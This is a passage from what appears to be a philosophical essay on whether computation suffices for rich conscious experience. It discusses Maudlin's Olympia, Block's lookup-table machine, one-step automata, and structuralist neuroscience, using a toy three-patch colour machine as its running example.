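| **No separate parts for the patches** | The eight-state machine, built as a single dial | A clock whose successive minutes we label S2, S3, S3 and S4 |

The mirroring requirement distinguishes the rows of this table, and the input sensitivity requirement distinguishes the columns. The replay meets the mirroring requirement because it has a cell for each patch, and changing the voltage in one cell would change the colour of only that patch. But the cell would have ignored its input bit if that bit had been different. The dial responds to every bit but fails the mirroring requirement because no part of it corresponds to a single patch.

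The mirroring requirement therefore gives a reason to deny that the dial has a rich experience, but it doesn't answer Maudlin on its own, because it gives no reason to deny that the replay has one. To exclude the replay, a computationalist has to add the input sensitivity requirement, which brings back the conflict with the activity thesis.

Requiring both components and alternatives does not help either. The replay with four frozen copies attached has a cell for each patch and would have responded correctly to other bits, so it meets the requirement, as the three working cells do. Yet when the bits are 1, 0, 1, its cells do exactly what they would have done without the copies.

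In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar argues that an organ or machine can sustain a conscious mind if its input-output architecture is comparable to a human brain's, whatever internal structure supports that architecture. He would therefore give the rows little weight, since on such a view it shouldn't matter in itself whether the alternatives come from working cells, a dial or frozen copies.

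Maudlin allows that a system may have to be describable as running a certain kind of program to be intelligent, and perhaps to be conscious. But he suggests that the physical activity itself must then directly support the program's counterfactual relations, as it seems to do in a brain. He compares Olympia to a film. Each frozen copy of Klara captures one moment of a working machine, as each frame captures one moment of a movement, and the arm passes from one copy to the next like the projector's light. A computational description can't distinguish Olympia from a working machine, because it leaves out which parts cause what.

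For components, the suggestion is that they should act on one another during the episode. The three working cells do, since each takes its colour from its neighbour. The cells in the replay don't, because each follows its own recording, and adding frozen copies doesn't change that. This requirement fits the earlier case for mirroring, since it requires components that are actually in use. But it doesn't settle what to say about the cells that copy one another on 1, 0, 1 and would jam after any other bit, because they interact just as the working cells do and lack only the alternatives.

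### Are the alternatives part of the experience?

The argument for mirroring began from the claim that some experiences are rich, which means that their features could have been different. This could mean that the viewer could have had a different experience at that very moment, or only that different experiences are possible. The definition of richness requires only the second, and other experiences remain possible even if something briefly prevents this viewer from having them. On this reading, a replay could underlie a rich experience.

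Mendola (2025), in *Introduction*, the first chapter of his book *The Neural Structure of Consciousness*, proposes a closer connection between experience and its alternatives. He thinks the modal structure of our nervous system can explain phenomenal consciousness. A thing's modal structure includes what is possible or necessary for it, as well as what is actually true of it.

One of his examples is a model submarine. A model with a frozen rudder obviously lacks something the original has. So does a moving model that goes through the same history as the original, if its rudder couldn't have moved any other way. To share the original's modal structure, a model would need alternatives at each moment that correspond to the original's. By this standard, the three replaying cells are like the moving model, and only the working machine shares the modal structure of what it copies.

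Mendola argues that colour experience has such a structure. Part of what it is to be a particular scarlet is to have certain similarities to other colours, including colours that nothing in view has and perhaps colours that nothing has at all. For example, scarlet has a special similarity to the pure red that is neither orangish nor purplish. When we see scarlet, he says, we experience the other colours as possibilities. He doesn't think physical objects really have colours with this structure, and he looks for its source in the visual system. Seeing red involves a pattern of activity there against a stable background, and that background would have given an experience of green if it had been active in a different way.

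If Mendola is right, a system that mirrors an experience needs both a part for each feature and real alternatives that correspond to the possibilities in the experience. The replay has no such alternatives. The activity thesis would then be false, since two systems could do the same things but differ in what else they could have done. A computationalist could adopt this idea as a reason why alternatives matter, though Mendola is not proposing a form of computationalism. He locates human consciousness in the nervous systems of living animals, but leaves open whether animal life is necessary.

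Mendola's argument is weakest where it moves from what scarlet is like to what the viewer's brain must be able to do. Suppose that while someone looks at a scarlet ball, a drug disables every pathway that would have given an experience of green, without affecting any current activity. On Mendola's view, the experience should apparently change, because it depends partly on the possibility of experiencing green. It's hard to believe that the ball would look any different. Scarlet could be very unlike green even if this person couldn't see green at that moment, just as middle C is lower than a note that a particular piano can't play.

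Real cases don't decide the matter. Mendola points out that people who are completely red-green colour-blind must, at least sometimes, have different experiences from other people. This could be because experience depends on the available range of colours, but it could equally be because their visual systems respond differently to the red objects in front of them.

Mendola's view offers a way to distinguish between idle parts, which Chrisley's reply lacked. The background that makes green possible is part of the same system that is active when someone sees red. The frozen copies attached to the replay are beside cells that don't use them. One could therefore hold that alternatives matter only when they belong to the parts at work. A piece of metal in a frozen copy would then make no difference to the experience, but replacing a cell that copies its neighbour with one that can only turn green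 might.

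## Lookup tables

A complete lookup table can respond correctly to every input without containing a working machine, unlike Olympia, which contains frozen copies of Klara. The table therefore meets the input sensitivity requirement, and anyone who denies that it has experiences must do so on other grounds.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block uses his table to argue against a behavioural account of intelligence. On this account, being intelligent (at least in conversation) means having the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. The account requires only the capacity because an intelligent person might be paralysed, or might prefer to act stupid.

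In the thought experiment, a judge types back and forth with the machine for an hour. English has a finite number of words, so only a finite number of conversations fit into that time. A huge team of programmers lists every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by working out what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. In a version that requires fewer conversations, the programmers choose a single response to each thing the judge might say, and the conversations form a branching tree.

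The machine has the capacity that the behavioural account describes, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. He allows that Martians who processed information very differently from people could be just as intelligent, but he thinks the machine's processing lacks a kind of "richness", though he admits he can't say exactly what that is. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, the example doesn't show that processing matters for intelligence, let alone for consciousness.

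Block's conclusion is about intelligence, by which he means the possession of thought or reason. A newborn may have little of either and still feel a stomach ache. To conclude that the table has no experiences, we have to add that experience also depends on processing, and that the table's processing is too simple for it. A computationalist who thinks the algorithm matters already accepts the first claim. The mirroring requirement would imply the second, at least for rich experiences, if the table has no components that correspond to their features. Without a requirement like this, a law of nature could pair the entries with experiences one by one, as in the example of the counter.

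In a footnote, Block comes close to saying that thought requires mirroring. He describes a robot whose controller follows a manual describing someone's psychology, and says we are justified in calling the robot unintelligent because the causal relations among its states don't mirror those among our mental states. This is hard to reconcile with his view that his Martians are intelligent, unless the mirroring can be fairly loose.

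### Four kinds of table

Whether a lookup table has components depends on what it lists. Block's machine uses a transcript table, which pairs each whole input history with an output. A transcript table for the three-patch machine, starting from red-red-green, has separate entries for the histories (1), (1, 0), (1, 0, 1), and so on.

A state-transition table pairs each state and input with the next state, as the sixteen transitions among S1 to S8 do. The email *Re: Mathematical Model of GLUTs and Lookups* (Corbin, 2008) considers such a table for the Game of Life, in which a grid of live and dead cells changes step by step. The table uses the whole current board as the address where the next board is stored. Corbin, who had given up strict functionalism, claimed that such a table would not be conscious, though from outside it would look like ordinary computation. Each board is made up of cells,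 but the table treats it as a single item.

We could also give each component its own table. Each patch's table would list its next colour for each combination of the input bit, its present colour and its neighbour's colour. That takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 entries per patch, or 24 in all. Twenty patches would take 160 entries, compared with about two million transitions for the monadic machine.

Finally, "lookup table" can mean a physical memory, made of storage cells and an address decoder, the circuit that selects which cell to read. Such a memory can hold any of the other three.

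| Kind of table | Components in the states | Components in the transitions | Separate working parts for the patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript table | None, if each history has a single label | Yes, but they keep track of past bits | None |
| State-transition table | None, if each state has a single label | Yes, the majority colour and the odd position | None, if the device is a single dial |
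| Table for each patch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Memory with an address decoder | Depends on what it holds | Depends on what it holds | Depends on what its address lines carry |

The transcript table has components in its transitions because we can sort the histories by their first bit, their second bit and so on, and later inputs never change those bits. So each of these tables for the three-patch machine has at least one of the three kinds of component. A state-transition table for the counter would have none of them if someone built it as a single dial, because the counter's transitions don't divide into simpler ones.

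A Turing machine works differently from a transcript table, though one might object that every computer is a lookup table. The machine's program is a list that gives an action for each combination of internal state and symbol, but it uses the same short list at every step and keeps its intermediate results on the tape. It can use one rule thousands of times on different parts of a problem. A transcript table has no intermediate results, and it needs a new entry for each new history even when two histories call for the same response.

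### How quickly transcripts multiply

Suppose the three-patch machine starts from red-red-green and receives twenty bits. A transcript table needs an entry for each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible histories, plus another 1,048,575 for the shorter histories, including the empty one. But the machine has only eight states, and it can reach only three of them from this start. Red-red-green is the right display whenever the number of 1s is a multiple of three, so it appears in 349,525 of the twenty-bit entries. The state-transition table has sixteen entries however long the run lasts.

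For conversations, Block starts from George Miller's estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences. This gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree is smaller because it stores only one response to each remark. If the judge types fifty of the hundred sentences, the tree has about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

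A small lookup table can be practical. *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, by the blogger julianrdcosta, compares two chips that multiply single digits. One has a memory with 100 cells, and reads 56 from the cell for 7 and 8. The other shifts and adds. For example, it can multiply 8 by 7 by treating 7 as 4 + 2 + 1 and adding the partial products 32, 16 and 8. Nothing in the first chip's lookup of 56 corresponds to the partial products 32 and 16.

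The memory still has components for the two digits if one digit selects a row of cells and the other a column. But these components represent the question, whereas the multiplier's partial products are steps in working out the answer. julianrdcosta estimates that the memory needs about 3,000 transistors and the multiplier about 1,500, so the memory does not have fewer parts. The multiplier's advantage is greater for larger numbers. For numbers from 1 to 100, the table needs 10,000 entries, but the multiplier needs only a few more stages.

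### Did the maker do the thinking?

If Block's machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) uses a similar idea to locate the consciousness behind a giant lookup table (the "GLUT" of his title). A table that produces the conversation of a conscious person is extremely improbable, so he asks where it came from. The obvious way to make one is to run a model of a human brain on every possible series of inputs and record the results. This would create vast numbers of people, some of them in extreme pain, before anyone used the table. Yudkowsky compares the finished table to a mobile phone, which produces talk about consciousness because a conscious person is on the line.

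Someone could instead generate tables at random and pick one that sounds human. Yudkowsky replies that whatever picked it is probably conscious.

This may well explain why the table produces sentences about consciousness, but it doesn't give the table any experiences. The people who made the table had their experiences while they were making it, and Maudlin inferred that whatever determines an episode must be going on while the episode lasts. The phone comparison is also misleading, for a reason Block gives when discussing a two-way radio. The person at the other end of a radio hears the question and thinks of an answer, but the table's programmers never receive the judge's remarks.

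A table that nobody designed is a better test. Block says that a machine produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent as one produced by programmers, because its processing would be just as elementary. Yudkowsky says that a table drawn by pure chance would not be conscious. Both rely on what the table does when someone uses it. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, excludes from the thought experiment any table made by having sentient beings act out all the responses. A computationalist should accept that rule, because physically identical tables carry out the same computations whoever made them.

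### Too large to exist

Another way to avoid the problem is to say that nobody could build a large enough table. julianrdcosta makes this point against Erik Hoel, who argues that no testable and non-trivial theory could count today's large language models as conscious. Hoel imagines replacing a model with a lookup table that gives the same outputs. If a theory makes predictions from a system's internal workings, the replacement can change its prediction while the behavioural evidence stays the same, so the theory is wrong about at least one of the two systems. If it makes predictions from behaviour alone, no behavioural evidence could refute it.

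julianrdcosta replies that there is no behavioural evidence from a table that cannot exist. One fairly small language model, Pythia-12b, takes up about 40 gigabytes. It can read up to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,688, so a table of its outputs for every possible input would take up 1.8 × 10⁹⁶⁴¹ bytes. A response below the post, evidently from Hoel, compares this to defending general relativity against a machine that would refute it by pointing out that the machine is too big to build. It adds that Hoel's argument connects the language model to the table through a chain of other substitutes, so it doesn't rest on the table alone.

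The numbers show that anything we meet that converses fluently for an hour is not using a transcript table, so fluent conversation is evidence of a more structured mechanism. But the mirroring requirement is about which computations would be enough for a rich experience, and a computation can be enough in principle even if nobody could build a machine to carry it out. Block likewise says that his argument needs only the logical possibility of the machine. He adds that if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, the machine's tapes might fit inside a head.

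The size of a lookup table also grows with the richness of the experience. Block imagines Martians whose eyes deliver pictures made of black and white dots. A ten-by-ten picture has 100 features that can vary separately. A table with an entry for every such picture needs 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, entries, while 100 two-valued components can register any of them. So the richer the experience, the less feasible it is to do without components. But this obstacle is only practical, and it is negligible for the three patches, since all the displays for the twenty-bit histories would fit into 393 kilobytes.

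Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that the definition of intelligence could require a system to respond sensibly without exponential growth in the resources it needs. Block answers that this already concedes his main point, because the requirement is a condition on internal processing. He also doubts that it would exclude every unintelligent machine. A computer could imitate you by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body, solving the same equations over and over without exponential growth, but he thinks it would arguably not be intelligent. That computer would presumably need components for an enormous number of particles, so his example suggests that having many components is not enough for intelligence either.

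### The parts of a real memory

Any table that someone uses is in a physical device, and the device has parts. julianrdcosta points out that a table in the abstract has no behaviour until hardware looks things up in it. The post's argument shows only that a system that behaves like a language model must have some nontrivial internal structure, which could be the wrong kind for consciousness. This is weaker than the claim in the post's title, that any large enough table that someone could build must be conscious.

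A memory that holds the transcript table for twenty bits might have a decoder built as a tree of two-way switches, with each bit of the history setting one level. The tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 1,048,575 switches, and a signal passes through twenty of them to reach the right entry. Each level corresponds to a past input rather than to a patch. Changing one bit from 0 to 1 moves all the colours round one place, so red-red-green becomes green-red-red and two patches change at once.

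The bits determine the display by a short rule, which is to rotate the starting display one place for every 1. So this table might just satisfy the weaker mirroring requirement, that several components together determine the features by a simple rule. But the rule is short only because the three-patch machine is simple. In Block's machine, the rule for getting from the judge's remarks to a sensible reply would presumably be about as complicated as the thinking the table replaces.

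The result is different if the memory holds the state-transition table. Suppose three cells store the current colours, and these three bits and the input bit form a four-bit address. The decoder activates one of sixteen lines, and the entry on that line replaces the colours in the cells with the next three. Each patch now has a separate part that helps determine what happens next. If an engineer changes one cell by hand, only one patch changes, and each later input of 1 moves the change round the ring, as it would if the three cells copied one another. Although this device only looks things up, it implements the machine with three components on Chalmers's definition, unlike the dial with eight positions.

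A computationalist who thinks rich experience requires components therefore can't dismiss a device just because it uses a lookup table. This memory has the required components between steps, although within each step all three colours pass through a single active line.

### The same minimal machine

The last defence of the table accepts that it works differently from other machines but denies that this matters. A complete table gives the same outputs as a working machine for every possible input, so perhaps they are the same machine at bottom. The earlier proposal by Kanai and Ma to merge states that lead to the same outputs makes this precise. If δ\*(*x*, *w*) is the state that a system reaches from state *x* after the string of inputs *w*, and *o* gives the output in each state, then *x* and *y* are equivalent when

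*o*(δ\*(*x*, *w*)) = *o*(δ\*(*y*, *w*)) for every string *w*.

The quotient is the machine that we get by merging all equivalent states, ignoring any states that the system can't reach from its start.

We can apply this to the transcript table by treating each history as a state. The histories (1), (1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) all lead from red-red-green to green-red-red, and the same later bits always produce the same displays after each of them, so the three merge. The other histories merge in the same way, leaving three states, one for each remainder when we divide the number of 1s by three. These are S2, S3 and S4, with the same transitions as before. Three cells that copy one another have the same quotient if they start from red-red-green.

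This works only if the table never runs out. If it stops after twenty bits, a nineteen-bit history allows one more response and a twenty-bit history allows none, so they can't merge. The quotient then has 60 states: one at the start, two after the first bit, and three after each of the other nineteen. Its states record both the display and how much of the table is left. Block's one-hour table has a similar limit, though Block points out that people can't converse forever either.

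If experience depended only on the quotient, anything with the same outputs as the working machine, including an endless table, would have the same experiences. Kanai and Ma show what changes when the comparison includes internal mechanisms, using a machine with two internal bits, *x* and *y*, and an input *u*. The machine outputs *x*. At each step, *x* takes the old value of *y*, while *y* becomes 1 if the old *x* and *u* differ and 0 if they match.

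Suppose *x* is 0, *y* is 1 and every input is 0. The outputs are then 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. If someone first sets *x* to 1, the outputs are 1, 1, 1, 1. A table that lists only the output for each history has no part that we could set in the same way, and no part whose value we could read as *y*. On the new proposal, two states merge only if they would lead to the same internal readings as well as the same outputs after every admissible intervention. The table then no longer has the same structure as the machine. (The same goes for an "unfolded" version that uses new parts at each step.)

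Kanai and Ma accept that a table could pass if its physical organisation supported all the same interventions and readings, though they would no longer call it a mere table. The memory with three colour cells seems to be such a device, at least if we look at the cells only between steps.

The proposal defines the difference between the table and the working machine, but it does not settle whether that difference matters to experience. Kanai and Ma count an intervention as admissible only if it belongs to the system's own organisation. They concede that one system can have several such organisations at different levels of detail, and that they have no principle for choosing among them. Their main result is also conditional. If conscious properties depend on this enriched structure, systems that share the structure share those properties. Someone who thinks only inputs and outputs matter will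 reject the condition, so a computationalist still needs an argument like the one from mirroring.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) objects from the opposite direction, arguing that this approach merely moves the abstraction from labels to causal structure. Two systems could have the same causal structure but different physical constitutions. This objection is a reason to reject computationalism, but it doesn't support the view that lookup tables are conscious.

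### A network, a table and a chatbot

In the companion paper, Ma and Kanai propose two minimum conditions instead of a full account of when two systems have the same organisation. First, a computational property that matters to consciousness must not depend on how anyone names the system's variables. Second, it must belong to an organisation in which several variables constrain one another and respond in characteristic ways when someone interferes with them. A bimetallic strip, which bends as it warms, meets the first condition. It also responds reliably to interference, but it fails the second condition because, described simply, it has only one variable.

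A Hopfield network meets both conditions. It consists of simple units that influence one another until they settle into one of several stored patterns. A tiny version could have three patches, each taking on the colour of the other two whenever those two match. If all three are red and someone turns one green, it goes back to red, but if someone turns two green, the third turns green too. Ma and Kanai think consciousness probably requires much more, such as a system's modelling itself, so they don't conclude that such networks are conscious.

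They say a table that stores the network's outputs fails the second condition because it doesn't share the network's organised set of states, and interfering with the table's intermediate states has either no defined effect or an uninformative one.

Ma and Kanai draw a more limited conclusion about a standard chatbot, which is that it lacks the required organisation from one session to the next. This leaves open whether the chatbot has it within a session. Such a chatbot uses a transformer, a type of neural network whose internal activity is transient, so anything that carries over is typically in the text so far, an external memory or the model's weights.

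The verdict on the table is right for a transcript table but hasty for some other tables. Suppose three cells hold the colours of the tiny Hopfield network and serve as the address for a list of eight entries, each giving the display the network would settle into. If someone turns one of three red patches green, the device looks up green-red-red and finds red-red-red, and if someone turns two green, it finds green-green-green. Interference therefore has the same final effects as in the network. But the device reaches the final display in a single step through the decoder, whereas in the network the patches change colour because of one another.

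## Machines that do everything in one step

A device that looks up where a Hopfield network would settle finds the answer in one step. But the number of steps depends on how we describe the machine, and we can describe almost any machine as taking only one.

The description of a single-primitive system contains just one operation, which takes the whole system from one total state to the next. It doesn't divide that operation into smaller parts.

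Having one primitive is different from having one kind of primitive. A NAND gate outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, notes that engineers can construct universal Turing machines from such simple parts. The three-patch machine needs ten NAND gates, plus three cells to store the colours. Let 1 stand for red, 0 for green and *b* for the input bit. One gate receives *b* at both inputs and so outputs its opposite, *b̄*. Three more gates produce the next colour of patch 1:

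*p*₁′ = NAND(NAND(*p*₁, *b̄*), NAND(*p*₃, *b*)).

This equals *p*₁ if *b* is 0 and *p*₃ if *b* is 1. The other two patches need three gates each, for a total of 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 gates. The gates are all alike, but they serve different functions because of how they are wired, so the machine has plenty of structure.

Suppose someone seals the gates and cells in a case and describes the machine by one instruction: "If the bit is 1, move the colours round one place." The description has a single primitive operation, although nothing inside the case has changed.

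### Brown's objection

Chalmers proposed combinatorial-state automata (CSAs) for describing minds. Brown objected in *Implementation and Indeterminacy* (2004) that a CSA can perform any computation in a single step, and repeated the objection in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation* (2012).

The problem is that a component's rule can be any function of the whole list. Suppose twenty components hold the binary digits of a number. The rule for another component could be "become 1 if the number is prime, and 0 otherwise". This CSA tests for primality in one step, without division or any other recognisable method. That is why Brown denies that CSAs represent algorithms clearly.

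He also argues that, without further restrictions, CSAs can "compute" uncomputable functions. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. But if a CSA can have infinitely many components and any rule, one of its rules could be the function that gives the right answer for every program. A finite CSA avoids this problem because a finite table could replace its rules, but it can still do everything in one step.

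Chalmers replies that little depends on how we divide a program into steps. This is reasonable for small choices about a machine's tape, but less convincing if an entire primality test can be one step.

His definition of implementation supports a better reply. The one-step automaton and an automaton that tries one divisor after another are different CSAs. A device that goes directly to the verdict doesn't implement the second, even if it always gives the same answers. So CSAs can represent the difference between the two devices. However, the device that tries divisors also implements the one-step automaton if we treat each complete run as a step, and the definition doesn't determine which of the two automata matters to experience.

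A step in a CSA has no particular duration either. Miłkowski (2011) argues that Chalmers's account is too narrow for the behavioural sciences, where timing and other properties of an implementation can be crucial. A computationalist could make timing part of the computation. Campero and colleagues think this would violate the letter of computational functionalism but arguably not its spirit.

### One step can act on many components

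Brown's objection shows that a computation can lack structure in its steps, but its states may still have components. Suppose a version of the three-patch machine receives the bits 1, 0, 1 all at once. It counts the 1s and moves every colour that number of places round the ring. For these bits, the rules are

*p*₁′ = *p*₂, *p*₂′ = *p*₃ and *p*₃′ = *p*₁.

The machine goes from red-red-green to red-green-red in one step. It still has a component for each of the three patches, and changing one colour at the start changes exactly one colour at the end. If an experience of the final display requires three components, this machine meets that requirement.

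The one-step machine has no counterpart to what happens in between, though. In the original machine, the green patch moves from third place to first, stays there for a step, and then moves to second. Someone who watched the whole run would see this, and could have seen the green patch move on without a pause if the second bit had been 1. The one-step machine is never in a state where the first patch is green.

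The mirroring requirement therefore gives a reason to demand several steps only when the experience itself has successive stages. Seeing three still patches for a second has no such stages. A computation can also have many steps without having components in its states. The counter takes seven steps to get from T1 to T8, but each of its states is a bare label.

### What makes an operation primitive

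In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block explains intelligence by breaking complicated abilities into simpler ones. In one of his examples, a machine multiplies *m* by *n* by setting an answer register to zero, then repeatedly adding *m* to the answer and subtracting 1 from *n* until *n* reaches zero. A circuit of gates may do the adding, but how a gate works is a question for electronics. For Block, a processor is primitive if cognitive science is concerned with what it does but not how it does it.

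One of Block's AND gates uses two switches and an electromagnet. Another uses a cat on a leash. If the cat sees two mice at once, it strains hard enough to lift a gate and let a third mouse reach some cheese. Block counts the two devices as computationally equivalent because they have the same input-output function. He says primitive processors are the only computational devices for which behaviourism is true. But two multipliers that accept and print decimal numbers are not equivalent, on his account, if one works in decimal and the other converts to binary and back.

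So a great deal depends on which operations we treat as primitive. If multiplication is primitive, Block's two multipliers are equivalent after all.

Block doesn't leave this entirely to whoever writes the description. He imagines an adder in which each gate is a whole computer, and says that its real primitives are the ordinary gates inside those computers. By the same standard, sealing the three-patch machine in a case wouldn't turn it into one primitive. But Block draws the line where cognitive science ends and electronics or physiology begins, and he accepts that this line is fuzzy. That may be good enough for explaining how a machine multiplies, but it would be strange if whether something was in pain depended on the boundary between academic disciplines.

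Percy allows steps of very different sizes, from a line of machine code to an instruction such as "produce the prime factors of X", provided there is a clear way to translate the large steps into small ones. He argues that attributing an algorithm to a physical system also involves choosing where the system ends, which parts are its inputs and outputs, and what their states mean.

Percy describes a device with two inputs and two outputs. Output A is 1 when the inputs differ, and output B is 1 when both inputs are 1. If we use only A, the device is an XOR gate. If we use only B, it is an AND gate. If we use both, it adds two single-digit binary numbers. Percy sees no obvious way to say which of these functions is correct. But the device has a definite causal structure whichever outputs we use, so the arbitrary choice is which part of that structure we call the algorithm.

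### The dilemma about inner workings

Block mentions that the gates of an adder could be people. One of them might watch two lamps and press a button whenever both are on. She has a rich visual experience, but in the adder she does the same job as two switches and a magnet. This isn't a problem for computationalism, because the experience belongs to her and not to the adder.

We can't say the same about a single-primitive system, because its one primitive is the whole system. Suppose two sealed cases each receive a display of three patches and show the next display. One contains a brain-like mechanism with millions of interacting parts, and the other contains a switch with eight positions. If we describe each case by the single operation that takes it from one display to the next, the descriptions are identical.

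If the inner workings of the primitive matter to experience, the computation in the description doesn't determine which experiences a system has, since both cases carry out that computation and may still differ in experience. If the inner workings don't matter, the brain-like mechanism has no more experience than the switch.

The second answer is very hard to accept. The first is less damaging than it looks, because the inner workings might matter by carrying out a finer computation that the description leaves out. But they might instead matter for reasons unrelated to computation. According to the SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block has recently argued that theories of consciousness neglect the possibility that the biological processes underlying the brain's computations are necessary for consciousness. One could reply that these processes are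 computations too, but Block answers that at some lower level we eventually reach something that isn't a computation.

He may well be right about that, but it doesn't follow that experience depends on the lowest level. A computationalist can hold that some computation at a higher level determines experience, though it is hard to say which one.

### Counting every computation

Perhaps experience depends on all the computations a system implements rather than on any single one. If components need separate physical parts, the three electronic cells implement a computation that the eight-position dial does not. It would then be consistent with computationalism for the two devices to differ in experience, and for the two sealed cases to differ as well.

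This escapes the dilemma, but the complete set of computations includes very fine-grained ones. The silicon chips in Chalmers's replacement argument work differently inside from the neurons they replace, so they implement different fine-grained computations. If these count, a brain and its silicon copy don't carry out the same set of computations, and computationalism no longer implies that they have the same experiences. The same is true of two three-patch machines whose cells behave alike but have different interiors.

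Another worry is that ordinary objects implement so many computations that nearly everything is conscious. Percy thinks this doesn't necessarily follow, because consciousness might require a very intricate causal mechanism. A billion grains of sand on a flat surface can form an enormous number of patterns. But if nothing else acts on them, each grain can fall to the surface only once, so the grains can't form long chains of causes.

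### Taking the finest level

A computationalist could instead say that only the finest level of causal organisation counts. This distinguishes the cells from the dial, and the brain-like mechanism from the switch. But it also distinguishes machines that a computationalist would probably want to treat alike. For example, an engineer could replace the ten NAND gates with three mechanical selectors, each connecting a cell to either its own stored colour or its neighbour's. The patches would follow the same rules, but the finer parts would interact differently.

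The finest level may not be computational at all. The level below the gates consists of moving charges, and a theory that ties experience to how charges move is hard to distinguish from one that ties it to what the machine is made of. We could stop at the lowest computational level, but we would need a principled way to identify it, and Block's border between disciplines doesn't provide one.

### Letting a theory of mind choose

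The most promising option is to use a theory of consciousness to decide which level matters. For the three patches, a theory might require parts that store colours and affect one another. The cells would then qualify whether they used NAND gates or mechanical selectors, and the dial would not. A one-step instruction summarising the whole machine would be accurate but irrelevant to whether the machine qualified.

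*From Maps to Metabolism* objects that physical facts alone don't determine how to divide a system into states or where to draw its boundaries, even when the system is a brain. Ma and Kanai agree that a scientist has to make these choices, but point out that those choices can be wrong. If someone claims that a sealed case contains three separate cells, we can open it, change the voltage in one, and see whether the others change. They think that once we have fixed the boundaries and the possible interventions, the system's own dynamics can determine the right level of detail.

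One measure they mention is effective information. We put the system into each of its possible states equally often, and measure how many bits of information the next state gives about the one we chose. Suppose the three-patch machine receives only 1s, and each cell has four voltage levels, three of which count as red and one as green. Each cell copies its neighbour's colour, but when that colour is red, the cell takes one of the three red levels at random. If we describe the cells by their exact levels, each provides about 0.81 bits, or 2.43 bits for all three. If we describe them only as red or green, each provides 1 bit, or 3 for all three. The coarser description scores higher because it ignores the random differences in voltage.

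But the dial also scores 3 bits, because each of its eight positions has a different successor. Effective information can help us choose how finely to describe the states, but here it doesn't show whether they have components. Ma and Kanai exclude the dial by separately requiring that several variables constrain one another. They also concede that different measures may lead us to choose different levels in the same system.

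Chandaria and colleagues describe another way to choose, based on a computational version of integrated information theory. On this version, experience depends on the causal organisation of an abstract machine, not on its hardware, and the machine must not be divisible into parts that could compute independently. The three-patch machine can be divided this way, into its majority colour and the position of the odd patch out, although it looks integrated when the patches are treated as its parts, since each takes its colour from a neighbour. The theory therefore needs a rule for which components a machine really has before it can be used to judge whether the machine is integrated.

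A theory that picks out the three cells only because the experience has three patches would be assuming the mirroring requirement, not supporting it. It needs another reason to prefer that level of description. Evidence from people who can report what they see could provide one, if changes at one level of description of their brains predicted changes in their experience better than changes at other levels did.

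## What brain research shows about shared structure

Neuroscientists compare the structure of experience, as people report it, with the structure of brain activity. This work might show which level of description matters to experience, and whether experience needs components at that level. But most of the experiments concern how similar colours look to one another, not how an experience divides into features.

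### Colours and their neighbours

Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021), in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, combine two claims under the name "neurophenomenal structuralism". The first is that an experience gets its identity, at least for scientific purposes, from its place in a quality space. A certain orange, for example, is the colour that lies midway between red and yellow and far from turquoise. The second is that the brain activity underlying experiences preserves the ordering of experiences in that space.

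If each colour depends on its relations to all the others, people who can't tell red from green must experience every colour, including blue, differently from other people, and a creature that only ever saw one colour couldn't know which colour it was. Lyre (2022), in *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, goes further and claims that an experience is nothing more than its place in such a structure. He therefore rejects the possibility of inverted colour experiences, which Chalmers accepts. Kob (2023), in *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness*, defends the structuralist method separately from the metaphysics, so researchers can use the method without accepting Lyre's claim.

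Lyre's map runs from neural states to experiences, and he describes it as a surjective homomorphism. "Surjective" means that every experience in the space has at least one neural state that maps to it, and possibly several. The homomorphisms between automata preserved transitions, but this one preserves relations such as "closer to this than to that". If *h* is the map, *R* a relation among neural states and *S* its counterpart among experiences, then

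*R*(*n*₁, …, *n*ₖ) ⇒ *S*(*h*(*n*₁), …, *h*(*n*ₖ)).

The map from neural structure to experience is many to one, because people can keep seeing the same colours after some of their neurons die and others take over. It also leaves out a lot of neural structure. For example, neurons differ in mass, but nothing in experience corresponds to these differences.

Fink and colleagues derive a practical test from this. If activity in a brain area regularly accompanies colour experiences but orders the colours differently from how we experience them, it only correlates with those experiences and does not underlie them.

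As with the eight aches, matching an ordering by similarity doesn't require components. A dial with a position for each of eight hues would pass the test if similar hues were at neighbouring positions, but not if the hues were in random order, so the test is stricter than a test for covariation.

### Judged similarity and neural similarity

Researchers usually compare two tables. The first records how different each pair of stimuli seems to people. The second records how much the brain's responses to the two stimuli differ, with each response measured as a pattern of activity across many recording points. If the tables agree, the brain activity preserves the ordering of the pairs by perceived difference. According to *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience*, distances between neural patterns often track perceived similarity across the senses.

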